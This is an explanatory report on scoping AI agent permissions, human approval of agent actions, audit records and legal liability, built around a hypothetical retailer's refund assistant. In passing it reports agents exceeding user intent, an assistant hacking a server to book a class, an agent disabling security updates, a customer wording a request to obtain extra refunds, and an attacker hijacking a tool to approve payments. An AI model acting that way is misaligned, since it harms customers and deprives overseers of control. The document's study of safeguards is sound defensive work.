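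Progent has to set its rules beforehand, and it uses a model to derive them from the user's request. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest and that any attack comes from material the agent reads later. This is reasonable when an employee instructs her own assistant. At the retailer, though, the user is a member of the public, and her request may itself be an attack. If she writes "this task requires a refund on all my orders", the model may produce rules that allow those refunds.

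The retailer can reduce this risk by writing a template for each common task. The template for damaged goods might allow one order lookup, one refund up to the price paid and one reply. A model chooses the template, but the order must belong to the customer's verified account, and the refund amount comes from the payment record. The customer's wording can then influence which template applies but not what it permits. The model will sometimes choose the wrong template, so its error rate matters. A vague message should get a template that only lets the assistant read and reply, so that it can ask what the customer wants.

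Templates work for routine requests, but someone at the retailer has to decide what counts as routine. If the customer would rather have a new lid than her money back, the damaged-goods template doesn't let the assistant order one. The support manager can add that permission, but then the assistant has it for every complaint about damaged goods, whether or not the product has a lid. The manager could instead write a separate template for spare parts, but would then have to decide how many templates are worth maintaining.

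## What do narrow access and human approval cost in finished work?

Leaving spare lids out of the damaged-goods template is an under-grant, meaning some tasks get less access than they need. The customer then goes without a lid or a clerk steps in. An over-grant lets the task finish but gives the assistant more access than it needs, which an attacker could exploit or the assistant could misuse by mistake. A deployer that narrows access will usually get fewer over-grants and more under-grants, unless it also gets better at predicting what each task needs. Approval steps also take time, because a person has to stop and read each request.

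### Noyan's experiment

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured both kinds of error on 600 written office tasks set in a fictional company with six departments. Each task's label lists the minimum permissions it needs from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The most dangerous permissions count for 3 points each, the middle group for 2 and the safest for 1, so an assistant with all 15 permissions has 31 points of exposure.

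Noyan tested three limits on permissions. The first, the role limit, gives every task in a department the same fixed set of permissions. The second uses a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to predict which permissions a task needs from its description. For the classifier, Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The third is a set of rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests.

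| Limits applied to the 100 test tasks | Risk-weighted exposure removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role limit alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limit and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

The role limit leaves most of the exposure because it has to cover everything a department does. Few companies would give an assistant all 15 permissions, so the role limit is the more realistic baseline. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under that limit.

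But under-grants were far more common than Noyan's own standard allowed. The standard required that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a permission they need, and that precision, the share of granted permissions that tasks need, be at least 0.90. No setting of either main classifier met both conditions. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate of under-grants could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%, but that whole range is above the 10% limit.

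Wrong refusals raise the 84.4% score, so it doesn't measure safety alone. If the classifier refuses to let a task read a database it needs, the 3 points count as removed exposure, just as they would if the task didn't need the database. A system that refused everything would score 100% without finishing any tasks. Noyan's other figures imply that a system granting each task exactly what it needs would score at most about 86%. Adding the role limit to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 percentage points, entirely because two tasks lost a permission they needed.

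The rules against dangerous pairs of permissions had no effect once the classifier had narrowed the permissions. Without the classifier, they removed 13.6% of the data department's exposure and blocked 31% of its legitimate tasks. The blocked tasks all needed to make web requests, and none needed to read uploaded files. But the department's role allowed both, so the rule took web requests away from the whole department. Noyan suggests blocking a task only when it tries to use the second permission of a pair. This would have spared 56 of the 57 tasks the rules blocked across the company, but Noyan hasn't tried it with a working agent.

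Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model, with six examples and no further training. It under-granted 11% of tasks, about half RoBERTa-large's rate, but over-granted 42%, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large. Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large as a security gate because a wrong refusal gives an attacker nothing to use. Haiku may be the better choice for a company that can't tolerate so many stopped tasks.

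Noyan worked alone, and a language model wrote the tasks. An independent expert relabelled tasks and agreed closely with the original labels, so the labels are at least consistent. However, all the tasks are legitimate, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when someone words a request so as to get extra permissions. Real requests are also likely to be vaguer than the test tasks, which would probably cause more errors of both kinds.

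### What a stopped task costs

The cost of an under-grant depends on whether a clerk finishes the stopped task by hand or adds the missing permission. In the earlier net-value formula, the retailer's average task was worth $1.50 after review and failures. If 21% of its 10,000 monthly tasks stop and clerks finish them by hand, the retailer loses $3,150 a month. At Haiku's 11% rate, it loses $1,650. If a clerk can add the missing permission for 50 cents of her time and let the assistant continue, the 21% rate costs $1,050.

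In this example, a quick way to add permissions saves more than switching to the classifier with fewer under-grants. But the clerk has to approve each addition, so this protects the retailer only if the clerk notices when a request is wrong.

### The 93% figure

Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Parkinson and colleagues, among others, cite this figure, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of users, the period or the kinds of action involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%, also without describing the sample.

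These approval rates alone don't establish approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. Many people take the figures as proof, but most prompts are for harmless actions that a careful user would approve too. If 30 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a user who rejects exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as a user who rejects 30 at random.

Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users are clearly willing to say no, but the comparison doesn't establish how carefully they review permission prompts, since they may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.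 Software that treats ten approvals in a row as a standing permission may therefore be relying on approvals given out of habit.

There is better evidence that frequent prompts lead people to switch off the protection. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

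### How well people catch bad actions

To measure how carefully people review permission prompts, researchers have to show them a bad action and see whether they approve it. Anthropic funded a study of 1,053 professional testers working on a coding task. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

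The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing approval prompts with an automatic check. Even so, people guarding their own systems could catch three times the testers' 13.6% of dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

A better approval prompt helps the reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from the full invoice records.

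| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

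Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last design also did better than the log, but the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance. With the best prompt, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long as with the short description and refused slightly more legitimate work.

With the short description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers still caught 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study. One likely reason is that half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, which would help keep them alert. Unsafe requests are much rarer at the retailer, so its clerks may catch a smaller share.

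Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the required actions.

Some of those seven actions may have been welcome. When asked about every action, 88% of participants approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, but 32% approved buying a $25 lounge pass, 35% approved permanently deleting an old timesheet and 21% approved posting publicly that the user was travelling. The money and files were imaginary, so participants might have been stricter if the losses were real.

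Another group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. It blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment couldn't test this. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully random.

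### Approving low-risk actions automatically

A deployer can reduce prompts by letting software approve the safest actions. Anthropic's auto mode has three tiers. Claude Code may use read-only tools without asking. It may also edit files within the project, because the user can review and reverse those edits. Everything else, such as running commands or contacting outside services, goes to a classifier that compares the action with what the user asked for. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

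In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A newer version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of paid testers. Those commands were clearly dangerous, so the 17% miss rate is a better guide to ambiguous cases, although 52 is a small sample.

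Yan tested a similar arrangement in which a model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that nobody had requested. The day took 120 seconds of people's time instead of 142, but participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no more than people who had to approve everything. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so removing the harmless ones could help more over a full working day.

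Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. These users may have been more productive to begin with, and the figure doesn't measure the value of the extra code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

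### Alternatives to asking every time

If an action is easy to reverse, the deployer can let it happen and check afterwards. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval methods for coding agents, using software that rolls back any command the approver blocks. It also tests a system that blocks nothing, but shows the agent a summary of its changes after every command and lets the agent undo them before the user receives the result. Salerno and colleagues recommend that when users decide on an action, they be told whether they can reverse it. Undoing a sent email may not help, however, because the recipient may already have read it.

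A spending cap works whether or not anyone is paying attention. It suits money, since ten small refunds cost ten times as much as one, but it is a poor limit on secrets, because one message can reveal all of them. Similarly, Parkinson and colleagues note that their own access budget doesn't limit the harm an agent can do with the access it has. They recommend either forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

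An agent in a test environment can make mistakes without affecting live data. Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability and many tasks need a connection to the outside. The retailer can test a change to its returns page on a copy of the website, but it can't use the copy to check whether a real customer received her $42.

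Batching puts several decisions in front of a person at once. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulated attack, the owner sees one request for access to 22 private repositories instead of 22 separate ones, which looks much more suspicious because the agent's task was only to summarise issues. But when a batch has an "approve all" button, a person can miss one bad refund among nine good ones.

For longer tasks, a few checks along the way can save work. If an agent makes a mistake in step 3 of 12, a check after step 4 means redoing two steps, while a check at the end may mean redoing ten. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) placed checkpoints where they estimated they would save the most time. In a trial with 48 people, this cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The trial measured time, not prevented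 harm, and had no group that checked every step, so it can't show that a few well-placed checks are safer than constant approval.

### Which action gets which treatment

The retailer can choose a treatment by asking how much an action could cost, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a clerk would be able to tell that it was wrong. Its hypothetical choices might be:

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
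|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | Automatic | It changes nothing and reveals one order |
| Send a reply to the address on the order | Automatic, using only that order's details | Nobody can recall it, but it can't contain other people's records |
| Refund up to $50 | Automatic, at most 20 a day | The payment service limits the loss to $1,000 a day |
| Refund more than $50 | A finance clerk approves, in two batches a day | The sums justify a look at the payment record |
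| Cancel an order before dispatch | Automatic, with an hour to undo it | The customer or a clerk can restore the order |
| Change the returns page | Test on a copy, then one approval | An error would affect every customer |
| Export the customer list | Unavailable to the assistant | No support task needs it, and nobody could undo a leak |

If a clerk approved every tool call, with three calls per task, she would face 30,000 prompts a month. At 16.3 seconds each, the median for the short description in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewing them would take about 136 hours, and she would probably stop reading long before the end. If she approved only refunds over $50, and there were 60 of those a month, she could spend 33.2 seconds on each, the median for the study's best design, and finish in about 33 minutes.

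A refusal also has to cover more than the single request. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject either one action or the whole approach behind it. If the clerk rejects an $84 refund, the assistant shouldn't be able to try two $42 refunds instead.

### Starting broad and narrowing later

Some deployers prefer to give a new assistant broad access and later remove the permissions it doesn't use. The case for this is strongest when nobody knows what access the work requires, because a few months of logs would give the retailer a better list of permissions than guesses made before launch.

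The objection is that firms rarely narrow access later. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says firms plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes", because nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. The article also cites a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 62% of whom agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The survey didn't measure how many narrowed access later, so Nandakumara's claim rests on his experience. His claim is consistent with the leftover pilot credentials described earlier.

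The retailer can learn what the assistant needs without giving it dangerous access to live systems. Noyan describes an observe-only mode, in which software records what it would have blocked but lets the task continue. The retailer could use this mode for reading orders and drafting replies, and try refunds in a test system. It could also set every trial permission to expire after 60 days unless the support manager renews it, so that the assistant loses access if everyone forgets about the trial.

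Parkinson and colleagues propose making this review continuous. If an agent requests the same extra permission in many of its recent tasks, the owner considers making it permanent, and if a standing permission goes unused, the owner considers removing it. The review period has to be long enough to include rare but necessary work. A retailer that looked only at March to May might remove its assistant's permission to extend return deadlines, which the assistant would need after Christmas.

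## Who answers for what the assistant does, and what do the rules require?

A trial permission that lapses unless the support manager renews it is only useful if she knows that renewing it is her job. The refund cap and the power to stop the assistant also need someone who knows they are responsible for them. Someone at the kitchenware retailer has to answer to the owner for what the assistant does, and the retailer has to answer to its customers and the authorities, mostly under laws that predate AI agents.

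### A named owner

OpenAI advises companies to list every agent they run, including pilots, and to record each agent's purpose, the systems and data it can reach, the actions it can take and its accountable owner. Naming the owner can be awkward, since staff in 1Password's survey disagreed about who is accountable when an agent causes harm.

Two security company executives quoted by Help Net Security give different answers about who should be responsible for what an agent does. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio would hold the business leader who approved the agent's use responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for the limits, including what the agent can reach and how quickly someone can stop it. Jason Meller of 1Password said responsibility belongs to whoever authorised the agent's access, "regardless of who was typing the prompts".

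Suppose the retailer's support manager wants the assistant to pay refunds, and the head of security issues the credential. He mistakenly sets the cap at $500 instead of $50, and the assistant pays $420 on a false claim. The head of security answers for the loss under Meller's rule, but under Nandakumara's he answers for the wrong cap and the support manager answers for the loss.

Nandakumara's division probably gives the manager and the security team better incentives. A manager who gets credit for the savings but no blame for the losses will tend to ask for every permission she can get, while a security team that gets the blame but no credit will tend to refuse. But Meller's rule does make somebody think before handing over a token. PocketOS might have discovered what its token could do if an employee had been required to sign for it. The retailer can use both ideas by having the support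 manager sign for each permission she requests and letting the head of security narrow or refuse it.

The assistant's owner must also still work at the organization. If the support manager leaves, a successor should take over the assistant at once, or its access should lapse.

### The record of a disputed refund

In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers that Help Net Security reported, 84% said they could see how AI systems reach their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The difference matters when somebody disputes a particular action.

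Suppose that in November the kettle customer complains that her refund never arrived and that the assistant had promised her $80 anyway. To settle this, the retailer needs a record that connects the person, the task, the action and the effect:

| Entry | Hypothetical content | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The customer, logged in to the account that placed order 48213 | Whether a stranger asked for the refund |
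| Assistant | "support-assistant", with the versions of its model and rules | Which software and refund limit applied |
| Task | Damaged goods, opened on 3 September | What the assistant had authority to do |
| Information used | Delivery on 30 August, payment of $42 | Why it accepted the claim |
| Action | Refund of $42 to the card used for the order | How much it tried to send, and where |
| Checks and approvals | Below the $50 limit, so no clerk had to approve | Whether anyone skipped a step |
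| Effect | The payment service's confirmation and reference number | Whether the payment went through |
| Reply | The exact text of the email to the customer | What the assistant promised |

The customer's bank can use the reference number to trace the payment, and the saved email shows whether the assistant mentioned $80. The assistant's claim to have paid her would not be enough to prove that it did.

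OpenAI recommends recording blocked attempts as well as completed actions. If the record shows that the assistant first tried to refund $80 and the payment service rejected the request, the customer's story is more believable, even though only $42 left the account.

Keeping a copy of everything the assistant read would make disputes easier to settle, but it would also create a second store of customer data that could be stolen. OpenAI suggests keeping references and decisions while minimising sensitive content. For example, the retailer can record that the assistant opened order 48213 without copying the customer's address into the log. But it should keep the assistant's full reply, because the exact wording may decide a legal claim.

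### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot, also concerned a refund. It was a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price and applied within a week of the first purchase, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

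The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that reasonably relying on that statement caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

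Air Canada weakened its case by not supplying evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and said an employee had quoted a fare of about C$380. The airline disputed the claim but produced no fare of its own, so Rivers inferred that any evidence it had would not have helped it. The airline also relied on contract terms it did not supply. The retailer would risk similar treatment if its customer had a screenshot promising $80 and the retailer had no record of the conversation.

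PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) overstates the ruling when it says the case established that companies are liable for whatever their AI systems state on their behalf. A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also lost because it had not taken reasonable care, so a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. The damages were meant to put Moffatt where he would have been without the wrong answer. On that approach, the kettle customer wouldn't automatically be entitled to the $80 she was promised. She would have a stronger claim if she had relied on the promise, for example by buying a more expensive replacement.

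A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*, an AI app gave a user the wrong address for a university campus and promised him ¥100,000 if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise didn't bind the company behind the app, because an AI system can't act as the company's legal representative. It also held that the company isn't liable for a mistake unless its own conduct was at fault.

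The two rulings can be reconciled because both depend on fault and the facts were different. The Chinese company ran a general-purpose app that answered a question about someone else's campus, while Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's own fares. The retailer's assistant is much more like Air Canada's chatbot.

### Rulings on assistants that act

The chatbot in Moffatt only gave information. The clearest appeal ruling on an assistant that acts came in Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop from inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the assistant broke its terms of service and didn't identify itself as an AI agent.

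In March 2026, a district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, explains that, in the judge's view, customers could let the assistant into their accounts, but Perplexity lost its right to be there when Amazon withdrew permission.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had accessed its computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the judges decided the customer had accessed them, with the assistant's help. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent back instructions, but never communicated with Amazon directly.

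The ruling is narrow. It concerned a temporary ban, so the judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win. They left open claims under contract or other law, and they indicated that an agent with more autonomy or a direct connection to the website could lead to a different result. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026).

This gives a deployer little reassurance, because the retailer's assistant contacts the payment service from a server rather than through a customer's computer. The judges also decided who had entered Amazon's systems, which is a separate question from who pays when an assistant buys the wrong item.

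Two other American cases concern the companies that make AI systems. A court allowed discrimination claims against the HR software company Workday to proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of employers, PYMNTS reports, but the decision did not find Workday liable. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). The suit could clarify what a developer owes to outsiders when its own tests go wrong, but its claims are so far only allegations.

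### When several companies are involved

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers responsibility for AI agents unsettled in the United States. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the firm says it expects courts not to treat agents as legal persons, because software can't pay damages or appear in court. Responsibility could still fall on the developer, the deployer, the user or any of several suppliers.

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) proposes that the law treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company is bound when an employee signs a contract in its name, and under this proposal it would also be bound when its software does so. The rule would give customers an obvious party to sue, but it is less helpful when the deployer acted reasonably and the fault lies in a supplier's product.

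*Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, in The Business Times, recounts an example from a Singapore discussion paper. A user tells her assistant to book a class at midnight. The server with her data is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. Nobody told the assistant to hack anything, and the model's developer has never heard of the company that runs the server. Liability for negligence usually depends on whether a company should have had the injured person in mind and foreseen that kind of harm, and both questions are hard to answer here.

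California's Assembly Bill 316, which is binding law, prevents companies that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology itself, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). Companies can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied it. This is guidance, but the consumer law behind it is binding, and breaches can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In one example, about an agent that handles refunds, the regulator wants someone with appropriate experience to review the agent's conversations regularly and correct it quickly if, for instance, it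 overlooks an extended returns period. That appears to allow automatic refunds as long as a person checks samples of them.

If the retailer sells to British customers, it therefore can't send the kettle customer to the company that built its assistant. It can try to recover the money from that company afterwards, depending on their contract. OpenAI's guide divides the work similarly when a supplier runs the agent platform. The supplier secures the service, while the organisation using it decides who may use the agent, what data the agent can reach and when it needs approval.

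Insurance can cover some of the remaining risk. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London launched a policy in May 2025 for businesses that face court claims over an underperforming AI product. As described, the policy would help with a customer's lawsuit but not with $1,000 a day in mistaken refunds.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

Security agencies have given deployers more detailed advice than the courts have. The main text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with two American agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on 1 May. It is meant for governments, industry and critical infrastructure, and the agencies tell readers not to treat it as legal advice.

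The agencies sort the dangers of agents into five kinds:

| Risk | What can go wrong | An example from the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job needs | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | The system is insecure from the start | A support agent relies on old permission checks, and an attacker reaches the agents that handle refunds |
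| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unexpected or harmful way | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools spread a failure | Agents accept one another's invented results as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, each with its own partial log |

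Their procurement example shows how these risks combine. A company lets an agent approve purchases and deal with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust this agent's decisions. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and exploits it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

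The example is invented, but each step resembles a weakness described earlier. The agencies advise protecting the evidence by giving agents no write access to the logs and having a person review any request to delete them.

The agencies recommend starting deployment with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and increasing access and autonomy in stages. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies want approval before high-impact actions such as deleting critical records. They advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature.

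In their strictest sentence, in the introduction, the agencies write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They don't precisely define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". But they devote much of the document to controls for sensitive and high-stakes work, including approval by several agents and a person. Perhaps they expect organisations to ignore the strict advice, or want to limit the damage when an agent meant for low-risk tasks ends up doing something more serious.

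### OpenAI's case for governed autonomy

OpenAI's guide, published three months later, shares most of the agencies' practical advice. Both recommend narrow and temporary access, independent checks on consequential actions, and a gradual start. OpenAI also agrees that the deployer remains responsible for the outcome.

OpenAI and the agencies differ on how much a careful organisation can let an agent do now. OpenAI describes its aim as "governed agent autonomy", in which enforced limits and good records allow an agent to take on more. Its examples include an agent that processes invoices and a support agent that reads sensitive customer cases. An organisation would have trouble justifying either under the agencies' strict advice. OpenAI would allow them if the invoice agent can't make new commitments and the support agent can't send messages without independent approval.

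OpenAI and the agencies also look for different evidence before an agent gets more access. OpenAI lets a company expand an agent's role as it gathers evidence that its own limits on the agent work. The agencies also accept gradual expansion, but they want security practices, tests and standards to improve across the field. A company can gather evidence about its own limits in a few months, but it can't speed up progress across the field.

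The two sides also weigh inconvenience differently. OpenAI warns that awkward controls may drive staff to less supervised tools, so a strict rule could make the organisation less safe. This is a fair point, and the agencies give it little attention. But OpenAI sells agents, so it gains when companies use them for more work. Security agencies have the opposite bias, because they may face criticism after a breach and get little credit for the work an agent completes.

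In later advice, published on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to balance innovation with security. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the agency wants autonomy to increase only as confidence and assurance mature. Defending a network is not a low-risk task, so the agency seems to accept some exceptions for more ambitious uses.

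At the retailer, both sides would probably accept an assistant that explains the returns policy, and both would object to one that can export the whole customer list. The kettle refund falls in between. The amount is small and the payment service caps it, but the assistant has to read a customer's order, which contains personal data. A cautious reading of the joint guidance would have the assistant draft the refund for a clerk. OpenAI's approach would let it pay once the retailer has tested the cap, the one-order credential and the record. The retailer has a reasonable case for automatic refunds because the possible loss is small, but that reasoning doesn't extend to every task an agent could perform well.

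### Industrial plants, banks and health records

Some sectors have their own rules. The following requirements are examples and don't cover everything a deployer must do:

| Sector | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial plants | Keep people responsible for safety, and don't let language models make safety decisions | Advice from several governments |
| UK banks | Assign responsibilities to named senior managers | Binding law |
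| Australian banks | Register accountable executives with the regulators | Binding law |
| US health records | Record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health data | Binding law |

The advice for industrial plants comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, the Australian agency and others published in December 2025. Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes, such as pumping water or heating a furnace. Under these principles, an assistant could usefully summarise a pump's sensor readings, but letting it decide whether the pump is safe to restart would go against them, because a confident mistake could injure someone and that can't be undone.

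Banks have the most developed rules on personal responsibility. Nandakumara says that UK regulators, under the senior managers regime, and APRA, Australia's banking regulator, expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. The underlying laws cover a bank's business in general and weren't written for AI. In the UK, regulators can take action against a senior manager if the bank breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. If a bank's assistant sends payments to the wrong accounts, the responsible manager would want evidence that she had checked its limits before approving its use.

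According to PYMNTS, the US securities industry regulator FINRA warned brokers in its 2026 report to develop procedures for AI agents that may act beyond what the user intended.

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires hospitals and their contractors to keep records of system activity. It also limits many uses of patient data to the minimum necessary, with an exception for sharing between providers for treatment. An assistant that books appointments may need a patient's name and a free time slot but has no obvious need for her psychiatric notes. For this kind of work, least privilege is close to a legal duty as well as good security practice.

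### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems and haven't started yet. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and controlling safety in critical infrastructure. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law in force since 27 July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as lifts.

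The Act divides human oversight between the developer and the deployer. The developer has to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, recognise when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The deployer has to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the system may present a serious risk, the deployer must suspend its use and notify the developer. Employers have to tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

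A support assistant that refunds kettles is unlikely to count as high-risk. That could change if the retailer also used it to evaluate its clerks' performance, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes monitoring and evaluating workers. The retailer would then need someone who could overrule the assistant's assessments and had enough time to review them carefully.

Deployers of high-risk systems must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a legal dispute. Rivers decided Moffatt's case 15 months after the chatbot gave its answer, so a company that deleted every log after six months would have had no record of the conversation by then. The retailer can delete routine records on schedule, but it should keep the record of a disputed refund until the dispute is over.
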